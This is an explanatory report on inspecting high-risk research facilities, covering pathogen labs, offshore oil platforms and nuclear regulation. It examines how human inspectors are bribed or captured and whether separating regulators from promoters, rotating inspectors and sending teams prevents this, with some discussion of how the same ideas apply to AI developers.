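# Inspecting high-risk research facilities: teams, rotation, pay, funding and the problem of corruption

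## What inspectors of dangerous research do and how they are corrupted

Some research can cause large-scale harm through accident, theft or misuse. Laboratories that grow dangerous pathogens are the familiar example, and companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now raise similar worries. Governments that allow such work usually attach conditions to it, and someone has to check whether the facility meets them. An inspector is a person with legal authority to enter a facility, examine it and report violations to a public body. Inspection protects the public only if inspectors can find violations and are willing to report them, and the people they inspect often have strong reasons to want them to do neither. Much of the most detailed evidence on how inspection fails comes from other fields, particularly the inspection of oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico,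 where federal investigators read several years of inspectors' emails.

### Kinds of inspection

Auditors and embedded evaluators also check such sites. An auditor is an outside professional who compares a facility with a standard, often under contract and without power to punish. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff, as Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to allow. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the checking in nine high-risk industries. Public bodies were more involved where the potential harm to third parties was large, the risk uncertain, the information sensitive and the facility's claims costly to verify. In aviation, public officials help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the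 evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. The comparison describes existing practice and does not measure which arrangement works better.

Inspections also differ in how long inspectors stay and how much notice they give. A resident inspector works permanently at the site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's do at power plants. A scheduled inspection gives the facility time to have the right staff and documents ready, but also to tidy up. Unannounced inspections are meant to prevent that, but their use varies widely. In the Gulf of Mexico, fewer than 3 per cent of offshore inspections in fiscal year 2009 were unannounced, against 92 per cent in the Pacific region, according to *A New Horizon* (2010), an evaluation by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General. Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some Gulf facilities, and helicopter pilots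 had to call before landing. Some operators stopped work until the inspector had left.

### One inspection from start to finish

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees work with agents such as the anthrax bacterium, highly pathogenic avian influenza viruses and botulinum neurotoxins. The program had 226 registered institutions at the end of 2023 and carried out 198 inspections that year.

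Every institution registered with the Federal Select Agent Program has an announced inspection when it renews its registration, at least once every three years. Between renewals, the CDC's side of the program uses a complexity score to decide which institutions to inspect. The criteria include the institution's size, the risk group of its agents, work with animals, large-scale growth of an agent and past compliance. A score of 100 or more makes a yearly visit likely. Institutions with lower scores can expect one visit between renewals, and those that only store agents will probably have a remote inspection. Laboratories at the highest containment level have an inspection every year.

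Before they travel, inspectors read the laboratory's registration forms, safety plans, earlier inspection reports and promised corrections. Where relevant, they also look up the lead scientist's grants and publications to learn what the work is for, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018). The laboratory's responsible official may hear of possible dates for an announced visit up to six months ahead, but may learn of an unannounced one the night before, that morning or when the inspectors arrive. The regulations, as reproduced in the program's checklist, let inspectors enter any site of regulated work and copy its records without notice.

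A visit lasts from one day to two weeks. Inspectors usually begin by touring the laboratories and storage areas, verifying the inventory, checking the ventilation and reviewing security and shipping. They then examine the records and interview staff, including support staff who can answer questions left over from the tour.

The inspectors grade each violation as low, moderate or serious. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* rates an inadequate sign on a laboratory door as low, failure to make a complete inventory audit when a lead scientist leaves as moderate, and possession of an agent without approval as serious. The sanctions, from mildest to most severe, are an order to correct the fault, closer monitoring, an immediate stop to one activity, and suspension or revocation of the whole registration. Officials can also refer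 a case for civil penalties or, if they suspect a crime, to the FBI.

The laboratory should receive its report within 30 business days and then has 30 business days to respond and 14 to dispute a finding. A later visit verifies that it made the corrections. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports, on average after 19 business days, and made only two findings that required immediate action. So few urgent findings could mean that the laboratories are safe or that the inspectors miss things, and it is impossible to tell which from the figures alone. Some registered institutions had earlier mishandled agents, which raised questions about the CDC's inspecting division and prompted the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018).

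### Why research is harder to inspect than production

Inspecting an oil platform is an example of routine inspection work. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) describes a typical visit. The inspector looks for pollution on the water from the helicopter, walks round the platform with a list of 827 possible violations, reviews the paperwork and watches the operator test whether each safety device trips at its set point. If a device fails, the inspector issues a warning or orders the operator to shut down that component or the whole platform. The standard a valve has to meet stays the same from year to year.

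Research laboratories regularly do new work, and their worst violations may involve no faulty equipment. The select agent rules treat it as a serious violation to do work the registration does not describe or to perform a restricted experiment without prior approval. The airflow, locks and protective clothing can all be in order during such work, so the inspector has to understand the experiment well enough to see that it differs from the one the laboratory declared. An older internal review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, found that laboratories had no standardised process for identifying their highest-risk activities, so inspectors could not simply ask for a list of them.

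Some violations involve only computer files, such as a genetic sequence or a trained AI model, which staff can copy, rename or delete and which an inspector will not find by touring the building. The inspector needs access to the computer systems and the skill to interpret what they contain. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of an AI model's internals, because the information is sensitive and the developers' claims are expensive to verify.

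The people best able to interpret dangerous research mostly work for the facilities being inspected. Offshore oil inspection had the same problem, even though the technology there changes more slowly than in a research laboratory. Only 39 per cent of inspectors who answered a survey by the Interior Department Office of Inspector General thought they had enough training to do the job effectively. Their checklists had not kept up with new equipment, and some inspectors relied on company representatives to explain the technology on a facility. The agency had no formal training programme, so it tended to look for recruits who had already learned the business in the industry, where they had also made friends. Higher industry salaries reduced the number of qualified applicants.

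### Four ways an inspection fails

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) inspected offshore platforms until 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in US history. Investigators uncovered misconduct in the agency's Gulf offices that took place before the explosion, mostly before 2007, and they did not link the two.

Bribery is the exchange of a payment or favour for a particular false or lenient report. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, describes the closest case to it in the Gulf, that of Donald Howard, a regional supervisor. Between 2004 and 2006 Howard accepted a fishing trip, two hunting trips by company plane and other gifts from a drilling contractor, worth about $6,678 in total. He then improperly issued a letter, apparently at the contractor's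 request, directing it to salvage a sunken rig. The letter seemed integral to the contractor's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance, more than 13,000 times the value of the gifts. MMS dismissed Howard in January 2007. He later pleaded guilty to making false statements, because he had left a gift off a disclosure form, and received a year's probation and a $3,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with bribery.

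Social pressure and sympathy can make inspectors lenient without any bargain. Inspectors in the MMS office at Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted lunches and free entry to shooting contests, and two of them flew to a college football game on a private plane with an oil company manager. Many had worked on the same platforms and had known the company men since childhood. When an oil company employee asked one inspector by email whether he took bribes, he replied that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". By his account, he was lenient because of the friendship, not the gifts, though he later denied ever neglecting his duties in return for a gift. Inspectors whom the Interior Department Office of Inspector General interviewed after the spill described blunter appeals from platform staff, such as "there goes my bonus" or a plea that the speaker had a sick wife and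 would be out of work. One company flew an inspector's brother out to a platform as its compliance officer. The inspector told the company that he could not do the inspection with his brother there, so someone else worked with him that day in his brother's place.

Ethics training did little to prevent this. Every Gulf employee had it annually, yet only one person declared any gifts or paid travel on the disclosure forms for 2005 to 2009. The gifts seem to have dropped sharply after MMS dismissed Howard, which suggests that one visible dismissal did more than years of training. But the evidence comes largely from the inspectors themselves, who had strong reason to say they had stopped accepting gifts.

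The prospect of a later job can compromise an inspector even without a gift. In June 2008 a Minerals Management Service (MMS) inspector was discussing a $65,000 salary by email with Island Operating Company, a contractor that ran platforms he inspected. He had recorded 16 violations in 47 earlier inspections of its platforms. He recorded none in the four inspections after the job talks began, and in August he resigned to join the company. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General presented this as a conflict of interest, which it plainly was, but the four clean inspections are weak evidence of leniency. At his earlier rate, four inspections would produce between one and two violations on average, and if violations occur independently, chance alone would give four clean reports about one time in four.

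Inattention is perhaps the most common failure. The Gulf region had 55 inspectors for more than 3,000 production facilities. To save effort, two district offices began to inspect low-risk platforms only every other year. They meant to rely on the operators' own inspections in between, but the agency never required operators to submit the results. Many inspectors believed that managers cared more about the number of inspections than about their quality. Outsiders can find it hard to tell inattention from corruption. One informant claimed that some inspectors let platform staff fill in the official forms in pencil and then traced over the answers in ink. Investigators went through 556 files, found a small number with pencil and ink variations, and could not tell whether anyone had altered them fraudulently.

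Michael Bromwich, who took over the agency after the spill, complained that the December 2010 evaluation contained "serious deficiencies and errors" and ignored recent reforms, according to *Report Finds Oil-Drilling Inspectors in Disarray* (Wald, 2010). The inspector general conceded that some findings might be out of date. Bromwich's objection applies more to the agency in late 2010 than to its conduct in earlier years, much of which the inspectors themselves admitted.

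### Material and cultural capture

Regulatory capture is the drift of a regulator towards serving the firms it oversees, with or without bribes. In material capture, officials favour a firm for money, gifts or a future salary. In cultural capture, they come to see their work as the industry does, through shared background, constant contact or respect for the firm's experts. A culturally captured inspector may be entirely honest. He believes the foreman who tells him that a fault is trivial, so investigators have no payment to trace.

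There is evidence of cultural capture outside the oil industry. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), who found that nursing home inspectors who identified with the industry in an attitude survey were more likely to give homes positive ratings. In the Gulf in 2009, inspectors in the Lake Charles district found at least one violation in 15 per cent of inspections, the lowest rate of the five districts, compared with 38 per cent in the Lake Jackson district in Texas. The low rate could reflect a captured office or better-run platforms, and two other Louisiana districts had rates of only 17 and 18 per cent.

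### The proposed safeguards

Reformers propose several safeguards against these failures. Inspectors would be independent of the body that promotes the research, so they would not answer to managers with a reason to take the facility's side. They would work in expert teams, because a company would then have to bribe several people at once, each inspector would have a witness when someone pleads for leniency, and experts overlook less. Rotating inspectors between facilities would interrupt friendships and leave a would-be briber unsure who will come next. High pay would give inspectors more to lose by taking a bribe, and limits on later employment would keep them from favouring a facility in the hope of a job. Where private auditors do the work, a neutral body should choose and pay them, because an auditor who depends on the facility for next year's contract has much the same motive as an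 inspector who wants to be hired. To prevent inattention, there would be enough inspectors for the size of the facilities, paid for by a special tax on for-profit developers.

Parts of the package come from older research on corruption. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite Klitgaard (1988) for the practice of sending teams to limit corruption, and their own study of Gulf platforms found that larger teams issued more and heavier sanctions. The argument for high pay starts from Becker and Stigler's (1974) observation that anyone who faces punishment has an incentive to influence the enforcer. That incentive can be very large, since a shutdown order cost a big platform more than $900,000 a day, nearly fourteen times the annual salary that the job-seeking inspector hoped for. But the formal models that grew out of Becker and Stigler's work assume that inspectors are influenced with money. Most of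 what investigators documented in the Gulf was friendship, sympathy and small favours, and it is not obvious that a higher salary would prevent these.

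## Separating inspectors from the bodies that promote the research

Governments have often asked a single agency both to develop a dangerous technology and to police it. This is convenient at first, because the people who understand a new technology best are usually the ones developing it. But the agency then has a financial or reputational stake in the activity, so a serious violation hurts the agency as well as the facility.

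Suppose a health agency spends $50 million a year on a laboratory that has promised a vaccine by December. In October, an inspector from the same agency finds a ventilation fault and recommends closing the laboratory for three months. She has taken no gifts and her report is accurate. Her director must decide how to respond, and he will also have to explain a late vaccine to the legislature. He might downgrade the fault from serious to moderate, or accept a promise to repair it in January. He may sincerely believe this is the right decision, and an investigation would find no bribe.

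Even when inspectors are honest, the conflict of interest remains, because their superiors decide how strict the rules are, how many inspectors to hire, which facilities to visit and whether to act on a report. A separate agency gives those decisions to people with no research programme to protect. However, inspectors then lose easy access to the developers' experts, facilities have to deal with two agencies, and officials who are blamed for accidents but get no credit for discoveries may become too cautious.

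### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, with nuclear weapons as its first priority. From 1954 the commission also helped private companies develop nuclear power, and it licensed the plants they built. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and gave them their own director, but the same commissioners still oversaw both promotion and regulation. During the 1960s a growing number of critics complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

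The Senate Committee on Government Operations, which prepared the Senate's bill to break up the AEC, thought the agency's regulatory side was "weak and undernourished". Its *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) compares AEC spending on regulating civilian reactors with spending on developing them. Regulation received $9 million of a combined $239 million in 1969 (3.8 per cent) and $54 million of $386 million in 1974 (14 per cent). The regulators had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff and one laboratory worth $1.7 million, out of technical facilities worth $9.7 billion in total.

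These figures are weaker evidence of a conflict than they look. Designing a reactor costs more than checking one, so the gap between the two budgets would be large even if separate agencies did the work. The regulatory budget also grew sixfold in the five years before the split, which suggests that outside criticism could strengthen regulation without a new agency.

The Senate committee's point about research is more persuasive. The AEC's safety research staff worked on its development side, and contractors did the research, mostly in facilities that the AEC owned. A regulator who doubted that an emergency cooling system would work therefore had to rely on tests run by the organisation promoting the reactor. The original bill would largely have kept this arrangement, but the committee gave the new regulator its own research office, arguing that the separation would be incomplete without one.

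President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). By then, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its regulation from its promotion, according to the NRC's own history. Budget officials expected the regulator's staff to grow to 1,923 and its operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million, with the largest increases for reactor safety and safety research.

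The split gave commercial power plants an independent inspector, but the government agency that ran much of the riskiest research still inspected itself. This was the new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the AEC's laboratories and weapons programme and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Senate committee noted that the new regulator would have no licensing power over ERDA's non-commercial nuclear activities, and wanted one of ERDA's own assistant administrators to inspect them instead.

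### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety. By 2010 it was bringing in about $13 billion a year, some 95 per cent of the Interior Department's revenue. The national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

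If the government's royalty is one-eighth of the value of production, a shutdown order that costs a big platform $900,000 a day also delays more than $110,000 a day in public revenue. The inspector never sees that money and probably does not think about it, but his agency's leaders have to account for it every year. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* that the MMS largely saw itself as a partner of the industry.

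After the spill the Interior Department divided the MMS into three. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and planning, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspection, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the money. In 2023 the department also moved safety oversight of offshore wind from the leasing bureau to the safety bureau.

It is unclear how much this changed. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan found that formally dividing the three missions had little effect on how the people responsible for them worked together. He thought the reorganisation did little to change how the government managed oil and gas, and he did not expect it to make future disasters much less likely. This is a serious objection to treating separation as a cure. The national commission had also found that the MMS lacked money, technical expertise and adequate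 rules, none of which reorganisation provides. But the main purpose of a split is to change who decides when safety and production conflict sharply. That may happen only a few times in a decade, so a study of ordinary working practices could easily miss the benefit.

### Pathogen laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program has a less complete separation. The CDC runs the part that covers threats to human health, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs the part for threats to animals and plants. Both agencies also own laboratories that the program inspects.

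The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, judges oversight of high-risk activities by five elements: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce rules. An independent overseer must be "structurally distinct and separate from the entities it oversees". GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found shortcomings in all five elements. In 2008, GAO had applied the same elements to the Energy Department's nuclear facilities, which the 1974 split left out, and concluded that the department needed to strengthen its independent oversight of them.

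The CDC and APHIS took steps to separate their inspectors from their scientists. In 2003 the CDC moved its inspectors into an office that had no registered laboratories. APHIS inspectors used to report to a director whose own division ran laboratories they inspected, but after 2013 APHIS let the head of its inspectors report directly to the agency's administrator. The inspectors no longer report to laboratory managers, but within each agency both still answer to the same agency head.

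A second safeguard was for each agency to inspect the other's laboratories. In 2012 the two agencies agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 they agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories owned by the Agriculture Department. APHIS then led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories that year, including one in December of a laboratory that APHIS owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the new rule, and nobody had set up a way to check that inspectors followed it. GAO did not report that these inspections were lenient, but the lapse shows that a written promise of independence does little unless someone verifies who leads each inspection.

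In December 2017 the CDC and APHIS adopted a joint procedure under which each leads inspections of the other's laboratories, and both confirm this before and after each visit, according to GAO's record of their response. The rule they now check is narrower than the one APHIS broke. Within the Agriculture Department, it covers only the laboratories that APHIS owns. APHIS can therefore still lead an inspection of a laboratory belonging to the Agricultural Research Service, which is in the same department, although doing so was one of the lapses in 2015. The CDC likewise leads inspections of other laboratories in the health department, and its officials saw no conflict of interest in this.

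Swapping laboratories is also difficult because the two agencies' inspectors have different expertise. CDC inspectors continued to take part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens than their APHIS colleagues. Program officials and many laboratory representatives told GAO that it helps to have inspectors close to the agencies' scientists, who can explain unfamiliar techniques or equipment. Great Britain gives the work to an independent health and safety agency. An outside review in March 2019 made eight recommendations for improving the US program's independence. By September 2020 the program had acted on some of them, and an official said that an independent board would regularly assess the remaining risks.

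The number of registered laboratories fell from 276 in December 2016 to 226 at the end of 2023. At that point the program was making about seven visits a year for every eight institutions. In February 2017 the program decided that all its visits between registration renewals would be unannounced.

Frequent visits by independent inspectors can still miss the main danger. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Neither the CDC nor APHIS owned that laboratory, so the conflict of interest that worried GAO did not arise. Some of the experts GAO consulted blamed the content of the inspections. The program had grown out of fears of terrorism, and its inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and matching records, down to checking that a "Rob" in one document was the "Robert"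 in another. The experts thought counting vials did little to prevent theft, because someone could take a small sample and grow more. They also thought the program had put too little effort into verifying that laboratory procedures, such as those for killing a sample before shipping it, worked. Program officials replied that this was the laboratories' responsibility.

More recent changes in US biosafety policy concern which experiments the government will fund. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, until the White House had prepared a new oversight policy. The order relies heavily on conditions in federal grants and contracts, so much of the enforcement falls to the agencies that fund the research. These agencies have the same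 kind of divided interest as the director in the vaccine example.

### How governments undo a separation

In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would reunite offshore leasing and safety enforcement in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026) reports that revenue collection stays in its own office, so the merger reverses only part of the earlier split. Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* reports that the department wanted to reduce duplication and speed up permits, and promised "no regulatory rollbacks". The offshore industry's association argued that having two agencies administer the same law had caused inconsistencies and delays. An environmental campaigner called the plan a handout to the oil industry. Neither side gives figures on accidents or violations in AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated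 after 2010 Gulf oil spill* (2026).

If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, the merger may change little too, but its timing is a reason to worry. Schuler (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that Congress has required 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska over the coming decades. The head of the merged agency will have to deliver those sales and decide when a platform is too dangerous to operate. Senior lawmakers asked for an investigation in July, according to Northey and Stevenson (2026) in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. Five days after that report, the department had finalized the merger, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*.

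The NRC has remained a separate agency, but two executive orders in 2025 reduced its independence. The first, in February, required the White House's Office of Management and Budget to review the NRC's rules. The second, in May, required the NRC to set shorter deadlines for licensing reactors and to consult the Defense and Energy departments about limits on radiation exposure. The inspectors who work permanently at nuclear plants remain NRC employees under both orders, but the orders affect their work indirectly, because inspectors can report only what the rules forbid.

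The government argues that the NRC had become an obstacle to nuclear power. In the May order, Trump complained that it charged applicants by the hour for prolonged reviews, and that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Administration officials have also called its approach "outdated and overly risk-averse" and said that energy-intensive industries such as AI need new reactors, according to an opinion piece in Fierce Network. The argument has some merit, because an agency whose only job is safety has little reason to consider what is lost when a reactor isn't built. But high construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities from building, so the figure of two reactors doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone.

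In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often opposes the AI industry, argue that the orders will make the public less safe because political pressure will lead regulators to tolerate more radiation exposure. They object in particular to pressure on the NRC to reconsider two principles without a well-tested replacement for either: that even a small dose of radiation carries some risk, and that doses should be kept as low as reasonably achievable. Their argument is a prediction, and they offer no evidence that exposure has risen yet.

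The AI Now Institute's short briefing, *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, adds that the Defense and Energy departments have reasons to favour rapid AI development and lack relevant experience with radiation limits. The claim about experience is hard to accept of the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's laboratories and weapons programme. The claim about their reasons to favour AI points to a better objection, which is that the Energy Department is the successor to the half of the AEC that promoted nuclear power. The May order therefore gives the promoters a formal voice in one of the safety decisions that Congress took away from them in 1974. A duty to consult is much weaker than control, and the NRC can still disagree. Whether it does will depend partly on its budget, which the administration has proposed cutting by about 8 per cent for 2027, and on separate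 plans to reduce the number of inspections.

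## Inspecting in teams

An inspector from an independent agency can still take a bribe, give way to a plea or overlook a fault. One remedy is to send several inspectors together. Between 2003 and 2010, inspectors in the Lake Jackson district of the Gulf of Mexico made seven in ten of their annual platform inspections alone. In June 2011 BOEMRE, the agency that briefly replaced the Minerals Management Service, announced that it would start using multidisciplinary teams (BOEMRE 2011). These would replace individual inspectors as the agency hired more staff, according to Petroleum News' *BOEMRE tightens operations oversight*. BSEE, the safety bureau that succeeded BOEMRE, usually sent two to four inspectors.

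### Why a team might do better or worse

A team can check more than a lone inspector can. On a Gulf platform, one member of a team would review the paperwork while the others watched the operator test the safety devices. A lone inspector had to do both. Members can also have different skills, so one can look for electrical faults while another looks for false records.

When inspectors work in teams, a colleague witnesses any plea for leniency. A company that wants to bribe a team has to pay every member, and any of them might report the offer. That risk probably matters more than the extra cost. If each inspector wants $10,000, two more add $20,000, which is trivial beside the cost of a shutdown.

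But each member of a team may assume that someone else checked a valve. Suppose a lone inspector has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a fault. If three equally careful inspectors worked independently, at least one would notice it about 94 per cent of the time. If relying on each other cuts each inspector's chance to 25 per cent, the team notices the fault only about 58 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the lone inspector.

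Members may also conform to the group's view. A junior inspector who is the only one to think a fault is serious may decide she is wrong. If a senior member writes the report and influences the others' promotions, he can make a deal with the company and expect them to go along with it.

Evidence from sport is mixed. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite McCormick and Tollison (1984), who found that adding a third basketball referee made decisions more accurate and deterred fouls. They also cite Levitt (2002), who found no sign that adding a referee in ice hockey changed the number of penalties.

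### How much protection three inspectors give

Suppose each of three inspectors would accept a certain bribe with probability 0.2, they decide independently, and any inspector who refuses will report the violation. The company succeeds only if all three accept, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. With one inspector, the probability would be 1 in 5.

Inspectors from the same office rarely decide independently. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that their chief is corrupt and can make all three go along with him. If each inspector accepts a bribe with probability 1/9 when the chief is honest, each one's overall probability of accepting is still 0.2, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the probability that all three accept is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.101, which is more than twelve times the 0.008 for three independent inspectors. A larger team would hardly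 help, because this probability can't fall below the 10 per cent chance of a corrupt chief. If the three are so loyal that they always act together, it rises to 0.2, the same as for a single inspector.

Cheating can create loyalty. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked participants to report their own performance on a task, let them lie for money, and gave each a leader who could check the report. Participants felt closer to leaders who checked less often, and considered them more moral, competent and trustworthy. This happened when the leader also gained from the cheating, but not when the subordinate cheated at the leader's expense. A chief inspector who never questions a lenient report may therefore be well liked, and his staff may be reluctant to expose him.

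The figure of 0.008 also holds only if one honest member is enough to get a violation reported. Under other rules, the same three independent inspectors give much less protection.

| Rule for reporting a violation | Whom the company must bribe | Probability that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can report it alone | All three | 0.008 |
| A majority must agree | Any two | 0.104 |
| The lead inspector decides | The leader | 0.2 |
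| All three must agree | Any one | 0.488 |

A team that has to be unanimous before it reports anything is easier to corrupt than a lone inspector.

### Weather and team size in the Gulf of Mexico

The most detailed evidence on team size comes from Muehlenbachs and colleagues, who studied 2,008 inspections carried out in the Lake Jackson district between October 2003 and September 2010. They could not simply compare large teams with small ones, because an agency may send more inspectors to platforms it expects to be dangerous. There are signs that this happened, as operators reported an accident or spill in the year after 14.6 per cent of three-person inspections, compared with 7.5 per cent of one-person inspections.

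The weather allowed a fairer comparison. Inspectors travelled by helicopter, and the office chose the day's platforms before anyone knew where the helicopters could fly. When high winds closed part of the district, inspectors who had planned to go there joined colleagues on flights elsewhere, so some platforms received an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to their safety. This became noticeable only after October 2003, when Lake Jackson took over the neighbouring Corpus Christi area and became large enough for the weather to vary within it.

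Muehlenbachs and colleagues made two estimates of the effect of an added inspector. The simple estimate uses all the differences in team size and adjusts for the month, the operator and features of the platform and inspectors. On this estimate, each added inspector was associated with 0.034 more orders to shut down a whole platform, which happens to equal the average number of these orders per inspection.

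The instrumented estimate uses only the differences in team size that came from uneven wind, measured as the standard deviation of wind speed across five buoys at 8 a.m. When this standard deviation was one metre per second higher, the average team had 0.062 more inspectors. Dividing the accompanying change in shutdown orders by the change in team size gave 0.252 more orders per added inspector, over seven times the average.

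This method works only if uneven wind affects shutdown orders solely through team size. The checks support this assumption. Average wind speed, wind near the platform and wave height had no detectable effect on sanctions, and the platforms that inspectors visited on days of uneven wind resembled the others.

The size of the effect is still very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.48. It is also odd that the simple estimate is so much lower, because it should be too high if the agency sent larger teams to worse platforms. The researchers explain the gap by arguing that very uneven wind was especially likely to produce teams of three or more, and that the third inspector made the most difference. But when they reweighted the simple estimate to allow for this, it rose only to 0.046, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

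The table below breaks the simple comparison down by team size. The last column gives the difference from a one-person inspection after the adjustments.

| Inspectors | Inspections | Share with a shutdown order | Difference in shutdown orders per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,396 | 1.5% | – |
| Two | 509 | 4.3% | 0.013 (not significant) |
| Three | 89 | 10.1% | 0.115 |
| Four or more | 14 | 7.1% | 0.029 (not significant) |

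Moving from two inspectors to three had the largest effect, while moving from one to two had no statistically significant effect. Only about nine of the three-person inspections led to a shutdown order, which is too few to show that two inspectors can collude but three cannot, or to support a rule that teams should have three members.

In the published version of the study, Muehlenbachs and colleagues suggest that agencies may achieve stricter enforcement with larger teams even if they make fewer inspections. A one-person inspection produced 0.021 shutdown orders on average, and the instrumented estimate for adding that person to a team instead is about twelve times as many. The simple estimates support this advice much less. Across all the Gulf districts, an added inspector was associated with only 0.010 more shutdown orders, half the average of 0.020 per inspection. An agency with a fixed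 number of inspectors would therefore be taking a risk if it made fewer visits in order to form larger teams.

The researchers found no statistically significant fall in accidents. Their instrumented estimate was that each added inspector reduced accidents in the six months after an inspection by 0.147, but the average was only 0.055. A fall larger than the average isn't realistic, and its size mainly reflects how rare accidents were in the data. The accident reports also came from operators, who might report more after tougher inspections. The study therefore doesn't establish whether larger teams make platforms safer.

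It also cannot show whether larger teams reduce bribery. The researchers had no records of gifts or job offers, and more orders could simply mean that more people were looking. Under the agency's pollution rules, an inspector who found one leaking component had to shut down that component, but an inspector who found several had to shut down the whole platform. If a second inspector noticed a second leak, the order would therefore cover the whole platform, even if nobody had tried to influence the first inspector. The extra inspectors also joined at the last minute, so a company had little time to cultivate them. If an agency always sent the same three people, the company could prepare for all of them.

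### Joint decisions in the laboratory

Researchers can observe bribes directly in laboratory experiments. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the common rule that two people should make sensitive decisions together. In Munich, 192 participants played ten rounds of a game, some as firms and some as officials. In each round a firm could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the firm a favour or do nothing in return. The favour cost the official 4 units, gave the firm 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders.

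Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. If a pair disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still couldn't agree, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block the deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25 per cent of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47 per cent of the time when each official received as much as a lone official would have, and 42 per cent when the two had to share the bribe. If the two had each agreed independently at the lone official's rate, about 6 per cent of deals would have succeeded. Firms also offered more when the officials had to share, on average 4.15 units instead of about 3.2.

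Discussion between the officials led to much of the corruption. When the two initially disagreed about doing the favour, they ended up doing it in 73 per cent of cases if each received the full bribe and in 53 per cent if they shared it. Only 12 per cent of the statements in their messages mentioned the harm to others, while 56 per cent were about how to get more money from the firm. Pairs were better than lone officials at seeing that a firm would keep paying if they rewarded it, and they used this insight corruptly.

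Later experiments had partly similar results. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found that groups in China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, both in offering and in receiving bribes. Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published the data, which cover 504 students, as *Converted data*. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Lambsdorff, in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, discusses anti-corruption measures that critics consider costly, ineffective or even counterproductive, and uses joint decision-making as one of six examples.

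These games leave out much of what restrains a real inspector. In Schikora's experiment nobody could go to prison, the instructions never mentioned corruption, and an official could block a deal but not report a partner. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often real teams take bribes. But they undermine the assumption of independence behind the figure of 0.008, since even strangers with no common chief persuaded each other. The Gulf results are compatible with this, because a larger team may find more faults on an ordinary day and still give in together when offered a large enough bribe.

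### The right to dissent alone

Schikora's results also suggest that dissent should count early. If the first refusal to do the favour had been final, only 24 per cent of deals would have succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 22 per cent when they shared it, close to the 25 per cent for lone officials. An early veto would have removed most of the harm from joint decisions, but it would not have made pairs much better than one person. The participants might have chosen differently, though, if they had known that their first answer was binding.

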